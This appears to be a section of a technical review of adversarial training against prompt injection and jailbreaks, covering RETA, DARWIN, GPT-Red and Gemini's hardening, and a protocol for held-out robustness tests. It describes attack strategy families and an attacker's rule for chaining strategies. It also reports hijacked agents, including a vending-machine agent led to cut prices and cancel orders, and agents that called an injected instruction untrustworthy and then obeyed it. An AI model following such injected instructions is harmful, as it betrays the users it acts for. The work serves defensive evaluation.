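Under the adaptive attacks, RETA's Qwen agent completed 55.8% of user tasks, the lowest share of all the defenses and slightly below the undefended agent's 57.5%. Meta SecAlign's Qwen agent completed 69.2%. Over the 240 tests, RETA prevented 23 more hijackings than Meta SecAlign but left about 32 more user tasks unfinished. The better choice depends on how much worse a hijacking is than a failed task, and it may be far worse for an agent that can send money. On Llama, RETA did slightly better than Meta SecAlign at both preventing hijackings and completing user tasks.

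Without attacks, RETA completed only slightly fewer tasks than the undefended agent. It completed 59 of 97 on Qwen3-4B, one fewer, and 44 on Llama, three fewer. On Qwen3-4B, however, the number of travel tasks completed fell from 13 to 9 of 20, which gains on workspace and banking tasks mostly offset. The written reasoning also more than doubled the average time per task in every suite on both models, for example from 7.7 to 16.7 seconds for travel tasks on Qwen3-4B.

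He and colleagues found that many tasks went unfinished because the agent treated everything in the tool output as unsafe, including details it needed. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in an attached file, the agent can only get the amount and the recipient from that file. A rule that each action must follow from the user's task alone is hard to apply here, and an attacker could redirect the payment by changing the account number in the bill, without adding any instruction.

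They also found the opposite failure in some hijacked runs, where the agent correctly wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out. The training scored the reasoning and the final outcome separately and never checked whether each action followed from the reasoning before it. He and colleagues suggest rewarding agreement between reasoning and action at every step. They tested only injections within a single session, so the results don't cover an attacker who plants text in an agent's memory or returns over several sessions.

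## Widening the attacker during training: DARWIN and GPT-Red

RETA's attacker was rewarded for strategies that its dictionary did not cover. Two projects from July 2026 widen the attacker in other ways. DARWIN adds to a written list of strategies while a defense trains, and OpenAI's GPT-Red learns by attacking many different defenders. Google DeepMind had earlier hardened Gemini against its own automated attackers and then let those attackers adapt to the hardened model, so its results are a useful comparison.

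### DARWIN's growing pool of strategies

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard, a filter that labels each incoming prompt safe or unsafe. They started from Qwen3Guard, an open guard with 8 billion parameters.

Their attacker is an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model that they never train. It disguises requests by following written strategies from a pool, which grows from 50 to 200. New strategies come from public sources such as community discussions and safety reports, from combining or altering existing strategies, and from revising ones that failed. A candidate joins the pool only if it is not too similar to an existing strategy and succeeds on at least 80% of a fixed set of harmful requests against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

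This design avoids one cause of the narrowing in Tava's runs, because strategies remain available in DARWIN's pool even if the attacker rarely uses them. But the second check keeps out any strategy that fails against Qwen, even one that would get past the guard.

If an attempt with strategy i fails, the attacker picks another strategy j and applies it to the already disguised prompt, using up to three strategies in a row. T(i, j) is the probability of picking j after i, and each result updates it:

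T(i, j) ← T(i, j) + 0.1 × [r + 0.5 × max T(j, k) − T(i, j)]

The reward r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and max T(j, k) is the largest probability of any strategy k that could follow j. The program then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With 200 strategies, each probability starts at 0.5%. One success raises a strategy's probability to about 9.5%, so the attacker can quickly favor a few sequences. Once the guard learns to block a favored sequence, each failure cuts its probability by somewhat less than a tenth, and the attacker gradually returns to the others.

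The guard trains for 20 rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. The attacker disguises harmful and harmless requests, with up to 20 tries per request to make the current guard mislabel it.
2. A larger model discards disguised prompts that no longer ask for the same thing or whose correct label has changed.
3. The guard trains on 25 harmful and 225 harmless disguised prompts, together with the same 250 requests undisguised.

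In all, the guard therefore trains on only 500 disguised harmful prompts. The disguised harmless ones teach it that an elaborate format alone isn't a sign of harm. When Qi and colleagues left them out, the guard let through 59.0% of harmless requests on JBB-Behaviors, a test for over-refusal, down from 80.0%. When they left out all harmless requests, it let through only 25.0%. Both of these guards caught more harmful prompts than the full version, so they would have scored better on a test that counted only attacks.

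### The test on excluded strategy families

Qi and colleagues reserved some strategy families for testing and kept them out of the attacker's pool, the check against Qwen and the guard's training. They separated families by how the attacks work rather than by wording, and removed near-duplicates with a similarity filter and a manual review. They used 30 strategies from the reserved families to disguise 100 held-out harmful requests. The attack success rate (ASR) in the table is the share of the resulting prompts that the guard labelled safe.

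| Training of the guard | ASR on excluded families |
|---|---|
| DARWIN, when its pool had 50 strategies | 54% |
| Further training with a fixed pool of 50 | 49% |
| Pool grown to 200, without feedback from the current guard | 38% |
| DARWIN, when its pool had 200 strategies | 26% |

If all the guards had started at 54%, further training on the same 50 strategies would account for 5 points of DARWIN's 28-point improvement. The wider pool would account for another 11, and the remaining 12 would come from letting the guard's mistakes influence which strategies the attacker developed and combined. This is one of the more direct tests of whether a wider attacker makes a defense generalise better, because the researchers excluded the same families from every version.

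Qi and colleagues say that "unseen" means only that a strategy was excluded from their own training pipeline. The developers of Qwen3Guard, the model they started from, may have already trained it on some of these strategies, and a reserved family may share skills with strategies in the pool. Earlier exposure would lower the ASR of all four guards, so it casts more doubt on the 26% itself than on the differences between the guards.

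Qi and colleagues also did not let an attacker with the excluded strategies adapt to the finished guard. With several tries per request, such an attacker would probably get past the guard on well over 26% of requests, though the language model behind the guard might still refuse them.

A second experiment compared ways of producing the training attacks, giving each the same budget and number of examples. It measured recall, the share of harmful prompts the guard caught, averaged over nine public benchmarks.

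| Source of the training attacks | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3Guard) | 84.7% |
| Fixed dataset from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Fixed attacker with 100 strategies, attacking the current guard | 90.3% |
| Growing pool without feedback from the guard | 91.7% |
| Fixed attacker with 200 strategies, attacking the current guard | 92.5% |
| DARWIN | 95.0% |

The fixed dataset and the larger fixed attacker both draw on all 200 strategies, so the 2.9-point difference between them suggests that it helps to write attacks against the guard as it changes. The larger fixed attacker did slightly better than the pool that grew without feedback. Starting with a wide pool may therefore matter more than growing it during training. We cannot tell from the test on excluded families, because its only fixed pool had 50 strategies.

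These benchmarks are less relevant to overfitting than the excluded families, because many of their prompts are plain harmful requests. About two fifths of DARWIN's gain over Qwen3Guard came from one benchmark, S-Eval, where recall rose from 52.0% to 90.0%. Recall rose from 80.4% to 95.2% on JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks shared online. Some of these jailbreaks may resemble strategies in the pool, which also came partly from public sources.

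Qi and colleagues ran DARWIN's attacker against the released defenders of two earlier co-training projects, MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment (LSA). With up to 60 queries per harmful request, it succeeded on 100% of requests against two MAGIC defenders, 97% against a third and 92% against LSA's. These defenders had trained against attackers that changed over time, so training against a changing attacker is not enough by itself to protect a defender from a different one.

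The ASRs are so high that the number of queries is more informative. The attacker needed an average of 2.8 queries against the weakest MAGIC defender and 20.6 against LSA's. Against GPT-5.5, it succeeded on 93.7% of the HarmBench requests and averaged 18.4 queries. LSA's defender may therefore have been about as hard to break as a leading commercial model, but without results for the undefended versions, it is unclear how much of this resistance came from co-training.

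Qi and colleagues ran the MAGIC and LSA attackers against Qwen3Guard and another existing guard, but not against their own guard.

### GPT-Red and its many defenders

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained from GPT-5.5, using about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). Its main task is indirect and direct prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

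For each training attack, the program picks an ordinary task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as an email or a web page. GPT-Red gets a harmful goal and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. It earns a reward only if that attack succeeds without breaking the rules of the scenario. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task, and both models learn from the result.

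In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues found that adding defenders helped, especially when each was robust to different attacks. Suppose one defender is vulnerable only to role play and another only to false claims of authority. An attacker that faces only the first can use role play every time. If it faces both at random, role play works half the time at best. To do better, it has to find out which defender it is facing and choose its strategy accordingly. Self-RedTeam's attacks stayed fairly varied with one defender, so several defenders may not always be necessary.

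To check whether the attacker had learned to do this, Wallace and colleagues trained one against nine fixed defenders, then tested the attacks it found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which they take as a sign that the attacker tailored its strategies. That is plausible, but luck could also explain the result. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded on one defender, and some may have succeeded by chance. Those attacks would do worse on any retest, even against the same defender.

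They also tried training only the attacker. The resulting attackers worked mainly against the defender they had trained with, did worse against held-out defenders and were more likely to collapse to a few strategies. This agrees with Tava's finding that an attacker narrowed quickly against a frozen defender. But the paper describes the experiment in two sentences and marks it "not shown", so readers cannot judge the size of the effect or the number of runs.

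OpenAI does show results for smaller experiments on defenders. Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against an untrained attacker, an untrained attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker trained through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out direct injections. However, those tests consist mostly of attacks from OpenAI's own trained attackers, which probably favors a defender that learned from a similar one. Only one of the six benchmarks, TensorTrust, comes from outside OpenAI. It is drawn from an online game in which people attack and defend passwords.

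### Testing GPT-Red on new targets and scenarios

Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against GPT models that were not part of that training. The attacks succeeded more often on older GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. This shows that the attacks also work on models they were not written for, although an older model from the same company is a fairly easy target.

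Wallace and colleagues took new scenarios from an internal copy of the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. According to the accompanying post, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and people did in 13%. The comparison seems uneven, because GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks, while each scenario appears to come with only one stored human attack. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack and much better when it could query the target, so some of GPT-Red's advantage comes from access to the target. Wallace and colleagues also warn that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

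Two smaller tests involved working agents. In the first, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. It got the machine to cut an item's price to $0.50, order an expensive item and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In the second, on ten held-out data-theft scenarios against a coding agent, GPT-Red matched GPT-5.5 on the easier scenarios and kept making progress on harder ones where GPT-5.5 stalled.

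### How GPT-5.6 did against GPT-Red and others

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and held out several kinds of material for testing. In the table, ASR is the share of attacks or attempts that succeeded against GPT-5.6.

| Attacks | Source | Kept out of training | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored injections | GPT-Red | The stronger half of its attacks, some datasets and all agentic coding | 11% at best, under 50% at worst |
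| New injections in the contest's scenarios | GPT-Red | The scenarios | Below 4% |
| New direct injections | GPT-Red | The environments | 0.05% |
| Stored contest injections | People | The attacks and scenarios | 0% |

The first row has the highest ASRs partly because Wallace and colleagues chose test attacks that had succeeded most often against another model. Training on the weaker half and testing on the stronger half is a useful check of whether a defense handles more than easy examples. But both halves come from GPT-Red, so neither includes strategies that GPT-Red never uses.

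The second row is an adaptive test, since GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The ASR in that row is also per attempt, while the 84% against GPT-5.1 is per scenario, so comparing the two as a fall from 84% to below 4% would exaggerate the improvement.

Only the last row has an entirely different attacker. People wrote those injections for a 2025 contest, long before GPT-5.6 existed, and none of them worked on it. A low ASR is less surprising for old attacks that nobody revised, especially since even the most vulnerable model in the contest resisted more than 90% of attempts.

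OpenAI's most striking improvement was against a strategy that GPT-Red's predecessors had discovered, in which planted text imitates the defender's private reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The attacks came from an attacker trained to specialise in this strategy, which OpenAI had known about for some time. The result therefore shows that training can fix a serious weakness once an attacker has found it, but gives little evidence about strategies that no attacker has found.

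OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities are unaffected and that the gains do not come from refusing legitimate requests. It tested for over-refusal but gives no figures in either the post or the paper. The defender's reward for finishing the original task at least discourages refusing everything.

### Gemini's hardening and retest

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, had reported a similar effort at Google DeepMind. They used three automated attackers to find successful injections and had a language model turn these into thousands of others in different styles and scenarios. They then trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore the injections and carry on with the user's request.

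Shi and colleagues first retested with 1,799 prompts containing injections written against Gemini 2.0. These prompts involved five tools that were not in Gemini 2.5's training. The ASR, here the share of prompts on which the injection succeeded, fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then ran the three attackers from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The attacks tried to make the model send a user's passport number to the attacker through an email tool, which was in its training, or a calendar tool, which was not. In the next table, the ASR is the share of test conversations in which the attacker's best injection succeeded.

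| Tool | Attacker | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP and Actor-Critic write injections in ordinary language and revise them after each result. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that make the harmful action more likely. On average, the ASR fell by 47 percentage points, but TAP still succeeded in almost every calendar conversation. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had used only the static test.

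The calendar results differ by attacker. TAP's ASR fell by 46% on the email tool but only 5% on the calendar, as expected if the defense were partly fitted to the tools in its training. Actor-Critic's ASR fell by 38% on both, so the protection against it carried over completely. The difference may arise because the attackers use different methods, or because each figure depends on a single best injection.

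After training only on nonsense suffixes, R2D2 resisted them far better than it resisted fluent attacks. Beam Search's results on Gemini 2.5 show a similar gap, even though that model's training also included fluent attacks. Random strings may be easier for a model to learn to resist, in which case training only on suffixes explains only part of R2D2's weakness. Beam Search's 0% success rate may also overstate the protection, because a model can remain vulnerable even when its defense makes the search less effective. When Shi and colleagues tested eight other defenses with each of the three attackers, injections written for the undefended model did better than adaptive ones in eight of the 24 cases.

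The main limit of Shi and colleagues' test is that it used the same attack algorithms as training. They acknowledge that this makes any protection against other attacks "unquantifiable". GPT-Red's tests on GPT-5.6 have the same limit, except those that used attacks written by people. Two contributors to the Gemini report, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr, are also among GPT-Red's authors.

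The Gemini team also recommended other layers of defense. A warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information, lowered TAP's ASR on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning accounted for most of this drop, since it had already lowered the ASR to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. But it would also hinder a user who wants the agent to share such information, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it is overfitted to their simple scenarios.

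### What outsiders can check

Other researchers can test most of DARWIN's claims because Qi and colleagues released their code, the pool of 200 strategies and the trained guard. Another group could run its own attacker against the guard or repeat the training with different families excluded.

GPT-Red is harder to check because OpenAI keeps it internal to prevent others from using it for attacks. Outsiders cannot rerun its training, inspect its range of strategies, or verify the claims about single defenders and attacker-only training. But they can attack GPT-5.6 with their own methods, which is a better test of overfitting than running GPT-Red again.

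A rival company has published one such test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that Anthropic issued with the model. The benchmark comes from the security company Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

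| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version | 20.0% |
| Muse Spark, from Meta | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than its predecessor here, although OpenAI reports that each new model resisted GPT-Red better than the last. One would expect this if GPT-5.6 had mainly learned to resist GPT-Red's own strategies, but there are other explanations. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so comparing the two models doesn't show how much those earlier attacks helped. Anthropic, a competitor, may also have used different settings from OpenAI's.

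The attack success rates themselves are compatible. If attempts were independent, a 20.0% success rate within 15 attempts would correspond to about 1.5% per attempt, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure of below 4% for GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios. The results conflict only on whether GPT-5.6 improved on GPT-5.5, and an independent group could resolve this by running several outside attackers against both models under the same conditions.

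### Held-out attackers in later system cards

System cards rarely say whether the attacks in a test resemble those in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the model's system card, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on injections through connected services. OpenAI describes these attacks as "known". Three earlier models had already scored nearly full marks (0.998 to 1.000), so the test cannot detect overfitting.

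The same update includes a harder jailbreak test, in which attackers adapt over several turns using strategies from OpenAI's internal red-teaming. GPT-5.6 did about as well as recent predecessors. OpenAI calls these results "directional rather than definitive" because it is still changing the test. The results fit Wallace and colleagues' statement that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks than on prompt injection. For the original GPT-5.6 release, OpenAI also reports using expert and external red teamers and more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for jailbreaks that work on many requests, and says testing will continue after release.

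Anthropic's published tests come closer to using held-out attackers. One of its system cards has separate sections on external red teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, in which outsiders can earn rewards for finding weaknesses. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against browser agents using Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might face, the true success rate could be as high as about 2%. An outside attacker counts as held out only if the developer has not trained on that attacker's earlier attempts, which matters when the same company tests one model after another.

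Google has disclosed less since its 2025 report on Gemini. According to VentureBeat, Google claims in the Gemini 3 model card that the model resists prompt injection better than earlier models, but gives no absolute attack success rates.

Results for repeated attempts are especially useful. In coding environments, VentureBeat reports, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, Shade, succeeded against an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Some scenarios therefore resisted Shade much better than others, which a developer could not have learned from the single-attempt figure.

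## How the tests compare and what makes a held-out result sound

The table lists the main held-out tests of trained defenses. Each arrow goes from the attack success rate (ASR) without the defense to the ASR with it. "Partly" marks attackers that converse with the defended model but may follow a plan made beforehand, and a dash marks a missing in-distribution figure.

| Defense | Trained on | Held out | Attacker adapts | In-distribution ASR | Held-out ASR | ASR counted over |
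|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | GCG suffixes | TAP | Yes | 69.5% → 5.5% | 66.5% → 60.8% | Prompts for up to 400 goals |
| Llama with SafeMTData | ActorAttack | X-Teaming | Yes | 44.0% → 8.9% | 80.5% → 49.1% | 159 goals |
| Llama with XGuard-Train | X-Teaming | ActorAttack | Partly | 80.5% → 22.6% | 44.0% → 18.9% | 159 goals |
| TRACE | Five multi-turn attackers | FITD and AMA | Partly | 79.0% → 12.5% | 64.6% → 19.6% | 120 goals per attacker |
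| Tuning on GFlowNet prompts | GFlowNet | Active Attacks | No | 96.6% → 2.1% | 88.8% → 28.1% | 3,072 prompts for each of four models |
| Tuning on GFlowNet prompts | GFlowNet | Stable-GFlowNet | No | 93.8% → 4.7% | 92.6% → 22.5% | 3,072 prompts |
| AdvGRPO | Its own attacker | DAN | No | 23.7% → 1.7% (WildGuardTest) | 39.3% → 24.0% | About 300 prompts (DAN) |
| Gemini 2.5 | Three attackers, email and other tools | A calendar tool | Yes | 80.3% → 32.9% | 98.5% → 51.4% | About 500 conversations |
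| RETA's pilot | Static attacks and RL-Hammer | Genetic search | Yes | – | 57.5% → 40.0% | 40 cases |
| Full RETA | Its own attacker | Five static families | No | – | 33.3% → 2.9% | 420 cases per family |
| DARWIN | A growing pool of strategies | Excluded families | No | – | 54% → 26% | Up to 3,000 prompts |
| Self-RedTeam | Self-play | X-Teaming | Yes | – | 88% → 80% | 50 goals |

DARWIN's 54% is for an early version of its guard, and Gemini's starting figures are for Gemini 2.0. The sizes for DAN and Gemini are estimates that fit the published percentages. The table omits the red teamers who broke circuit breakers on 51.7% of goals, because they never attacked the undefended model. Some rows count goals and others count prompts, so ASRs can be compared only within a row.

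### Allowing for different starting points

Let I₀ and I₁ be the in-distribution ASR before and after training, and H₀ and H₁ the held-out ASR before and after. The carry-over ratio divides the relative reduction on held-out attacks by the relative reduction on in-distribution attacks:

C = (1 − H₁/H₀) / (1 − I₁/I₀)

A ratio of 1 means the protection carried over completely, and 0 means none of it did. The ratio is negative if training made the held-out attacks more successful.

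For AdvGRPO, the reduction is 39% on DAN (1 − 24.0/39.3) and 93% on WildGuardTest (1 − 1.7/23.7), which gives a ratio of 0.39/0.93, or 0.42.

WildGuardTest is only a proxy for in-distribution attacks, because AdvGRPO's attacker did not write its prompts. To get a true in-distribution figure, Bullwinkel and colleagues would have to run the trained attacker against the defender before and after co-training. HarmBench and WildJailbreak would be equally reasonable proxies, and either one gives a ratio of 0.52. The random seed affects the ratio even more. In their three repeated runs, ASRs one standard deviation above and below the DAN average give ratios of 0.29 and 0.61.

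The next table gives the ratio for each defense that has both figures needed to calculate it. It also includes AdvGame and Self-RedTeam, using the WildGuardTest and DAN figures that Bullwinkel and colleagues list.

| Defense and held-out attack | In-distribution reduction | Held-out reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, TAP | 92% | 9% | 0.09 |
| AdvGRPO, DAN | 93% | 39% | 0.42 |
| SafeMTData, X-Teaming | 80% | 39% | 0.49 |
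| GFlowNet prompts, Active Attacks | 98% | 68% | 0.70 |
| AdvGame, DAN | 95% | 74% | 0.78 |
| XGuard-Train, ActorAttack | 72% | 57% | 0.79 |
| GFlowNet prompts, Stable-GFlowNet | 95% | 76% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5, calendar tool | 59% | 48% | 0.81 |
| TRACE, FITD and AMA | 84% | 70% | 0.83 |
| Self-RedTeam, DAN | 7% | 7% | 0.96 |

Self-RedTeam has the highest ratio because, by these figures, it barely worked on either benchmark. The ratio measures how evenly a defense protects, so it means little without the two reductions beside it.

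R2D2 has the lowest ratio, and its held-out attack is also the least like its training attack. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types by main mechanism and put GCG and TAP in different types. ActorAttack and X-Teaming would both count as multi-turn attacks. Protection may therefore carry over better between similar attacks, but these studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

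### What else can move the ratio

A held-out attack may be stronger than the training attacks. In RETA's pilot, the static families used to warm up the attacker had ASRs of 6% to 17% on the undefended agent, while the held-out families had ASRs of 25% to 46%. A defense that halved all of these ASRs would still have a higher ASR on the held-out families. Dividing each defended ASR by the undefended ASR corrects for this, except when an attack is so strong that its ASR stays near 100% with or without the defense.

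Testers can also separate strength from novelty by running every attacker against every version of the defense. Qi and colleagues did this with seven saved versions of DARWIN's attacker and seven of its guard. Comparing attackers against the same guard shows how much the attacks improved, and comparing guards against the same attacker shows how much the defense improved. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies got past the guard saved at the 50-strategy stage on 84% of goals.

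Giving the held-out attacker extra tries can produce a low ratio even when the protection carries over completely. Suppose a defense cuts the chance that any one try succeeds from 10% to 2%, for both familiar and unfamiliar attacks. With one try per goal, the ASR falls by 80%. With 50 independent tries, it falls from 99% to 64%, a relative drop of only 36%. If the in-distribution attacker has one try and the held-out attacker has 50, the ratio is 0.45. Both attackers should therefore have the same number of queries, and the tester should report the ASR after one, ten and 100 tries.

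Longer conversations can have a similar effect. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 4,053 attack dialogues with three to ten turns, scores each dialogue by its lowest-scoring turn. That makes sense for safety, since one harmful reply makes the whole dialogue unsafe. But if the judge wrongly marks down 3% of safe replies, it will mark down about 9% of safe three-turn dialogues and 26% of safe ten-turn ones. Comparing dialogues of equal length avoids this.

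The base model's original developer may already have trained it to resist the held-out strategy. If so, an undefended control will usually have a low ASR. A tester can also choose a base model released before the strategy became public, as Dabas and colleagues did in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*.

Attack families with different names can overlap. Xu and colleagues group attacks mainly by how the attacker produces a prompt, which doesn't always separate strategies. They class PAIR as "LLM-based" because a language model writes its prompts, and DAN as "strategy-based", but both can use role play. Holding out all LLM-based attacks would therefore leave role play in the training data.

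Cao and colleagues define their seven kinds of attack by how the conversation presents the request, which is closer to what a tester needs. Their list includes role play, false arguments and reversing the stated purpose. It lists gradual changes of topic and increasingly sensitive questions separately, but both depend on escalation, so a tester should hold them out together.

A judge may make more mistakes on attack styles it has rarely seen. Suppose it wrongly counts 10% of failed held-out attacks as successes but makes no mistakes on familiar ones. If a defense cuts the true held-out ASR from 60% to 5%, the measured ASR falls from 64% to 14.5%. The measured reduction is 77% instead of 92%, so the defense looks more overfitted than it is.

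Mistakes can also go the other way. Qi and colleagues kept a disguised prompt in their excluded-family test only if it preserved the original harmful intent. The check is necessary, but a judge that fails to recognize that intent under an unfamiliar disguise may discard the prompts most likely to fool the guard.

Scoring the same outputs with a second judge is an easy way to check whether the results depend on the judge. When Qi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in their comparison of seven attacks, no attack success rate changed by more than two percentage points. But two language models can make the same mistakes, so people should also label a sample of outputs from each attack family. Cao and colleagues report that one of their model judges agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, but agreement on one style of attack can be much lower than an overall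 figure like that.

Over-refusal lowers ASR for every kind of attack, so it can make an overfitted defense look general. If a defense blocks 90% of familiar attacks and 10% of held-out ones, the ratio of held-out to familiar reduction is 0.11. If the model also begins to refuse half of all requests at random, the reductions become 95% and 55%, and the ratio rises to 0.58 even though the model has learned nothing about the held-out attacks.

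When Qi and colleagues trained DARWIN's guard without any harmless prompts, the share of ordinary questions it let through on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, fell from 98.8% to 58.2%. Testers should compare defenses that answer similar shares of harmless requests. They should also write some harmless requests in the held-out style, because a model that refuses all role play, for example, has not learned to tell harmful role play from harmless role play.

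A held-out set also loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a defense all have a true ASR of 30%, and the developer tests each on 40 held-out cases. If the results are independent, the lowest measured ASR will average about 17%. Using the same 40 cases for every version reduces this effect by making the results more alike, but the chosen version may then suit those cases unusually well. A developer can avoid this by using one group of attack families during development and keeping another for a single final test.

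### How much 40 cases can show

A result from a small test can differ a lot from the true ASR. If n cases are independent and the measured ASR is p, a common 95% interval for the true ASR, the Wilson interval, runs between these two values:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The next table applies it to He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B.

| Test | Successes | ASR | 95% interval |
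|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, undefended | 23 of 40 | 57.5% | 42% to 71% |
| Genetic search, after the pilot | 16 of 40 | 40.0% | 26% to 55% |
| Genetic search, full RETA | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 3% to 20% |
| RL-Hammer, full RETA | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| InjecAgent family, after the pilot | 129 of 420 | 30.7% | 26% to 35% |

The pilot's interval overlaps heavily with the undefended agent's, so the drop from 57.5% to 40.0% could be chance. Full RETA's interval is well below both, so its improvement over the undefended agent is clear even with 40 cases. A tester would need about 125 separate cases per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the pilot's.

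He and colleagues used the same 40 cases before and after training, which can give a more precise comparison if they report how each case changed. In the pilot, seven fewer attacks succeeded after training. If training protected seven cases and exposed none, the probability of a difference at least that large in either direction by chance is about 1.6%. If it protected 12 and exposed five, that probability is about 14%. The before and after averages are the same in both situations, so readers need the case-by-case results to tell them apart.

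A large number of prompts can also make a test look more precise than it is. Qi and colleagues' excluded-family test had up to 3,000 prompts, made from 30 strategies and 100 harmful requests. If those were 3,000 independent cases, the margin of error around the final 26% would be about 1.6 percentage points. But prompts that use the same strategy tend to succeed or fail together. With 100 prompts per strategy and a correlation of 0.2 between them, an assumed but plausible value, the effective sample size is

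3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 144

and the margin of error is about seven points. Adding more requests would barely reduce it, whereas adding more strategies would.

*Heads of Security* reports the average and standard error over five attacker runs on the same 100 held-out goals. This shows how much the result varies between attacker runs, but not how much it would change with different goals. A sound test also needs several training runs of the defense, since AdvGRPO's ASR on DAN varied considerably between seeds.

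### A sound protocol

A developer could run a held-out test in this order:

1. Fix the families before training. Group strategies by how they work, merge those that share a mechanism, and publish the list with the date.
2. Remove near-duplicates among both the strategies and the harmful requests. Compare descriptions of the strategies as well as the wording of the prompts.
3. Train with each family left out in turn. Replace the missing examples with the same number from the other families, so that every version has equally large training data. Train one more version on all the families.
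4. Include an undefended control. Run every attack against the same base model with the same instructions and settings but without the defense.
5. Match budgets. Give attackers the same number of queries and turns, the same feedback and the same knowledge of the defense. Report any training they had beforehand, because an attacker that needs few queries during the test may have used millions earlier.
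6. Add an adaptive attacker and people. Tell both how the defense works, have them attack the undefended model under the same rules, and record which strategies succeed. Check apparent successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did.
7. Report the worst family as well as the mean, with an interval for each.
8. Report over-refusal. Include harmless requests that use the held-out strategies and, for agents, the share of ordinary tasks completed with and without an attack.

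The third step removes much of the problem of unequal attacks, because both reductions in the ratio come from the same attack. The in-distribution figure comes from the version trained on all the families, and the held-out figure comes from the version trained without that attack's family. The next table shows invented results for four families.

| Family | Undefended | Trained on all four | Trained without this family | Ratio |
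|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 60% | 6% | 12% | 0.89 |
| Claimed authority | 50% | 5% | 10% | 0.89 |
| Gradual escalation | 60% | 9% | 21% | 0.76 |
| Encoded text | 40% | 4% | 36% | 0.11 |

Encoded text works almost as often as it did without the defense, and an attacker who discovers this can use it every time. The training seems to generalise fairly well if we look only at the mean held-out ASR, which is about 20%, compared with 52.5% for the undefended model. A tester who held out only fiction would also have missed the weakness.

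This protocol takes more compute than most of the tests above because it requires one training run per family and one on all families, each repeated with several seeds. *ToolHazard* runs a smaller version of the third step by comparing a defense trained on three injection strategies with one trained on all six. A developer with limited compute could hold out only two or three families that differ greatly from one another, since these are the most likely to expose a weakness.

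### What a finite test can refute

No finite set of held-out attacks can represent every future attacker. An experiment on a language-model defense covers only the attackers it includes, whereas formal security definitions in cryptography, as Nasr and colleagues explain, cover all possible attackers within stated limits on computing power.

A single sound counterexample is enough to refute a developer's claim that a defense resists unfamiliar strategies. If attacks from one held-out family succeed almost as often as they do without the defense, the claim is false as stated, even if that family isn't typical of future attacks.

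A good result can show that the training protects against the families in the test, or that one defense protects against them better than another, but it cannot establish an upper limit on the ASR of future attackers. If a tester draws ten families at random from a large pool and the defense blocks all ten, as many as 26% of the families in the pool could still get past it, since ten random draws would miss all of those about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the tester draws 30 families and the defense blocks them all, about 10% of the pool could still get past it.

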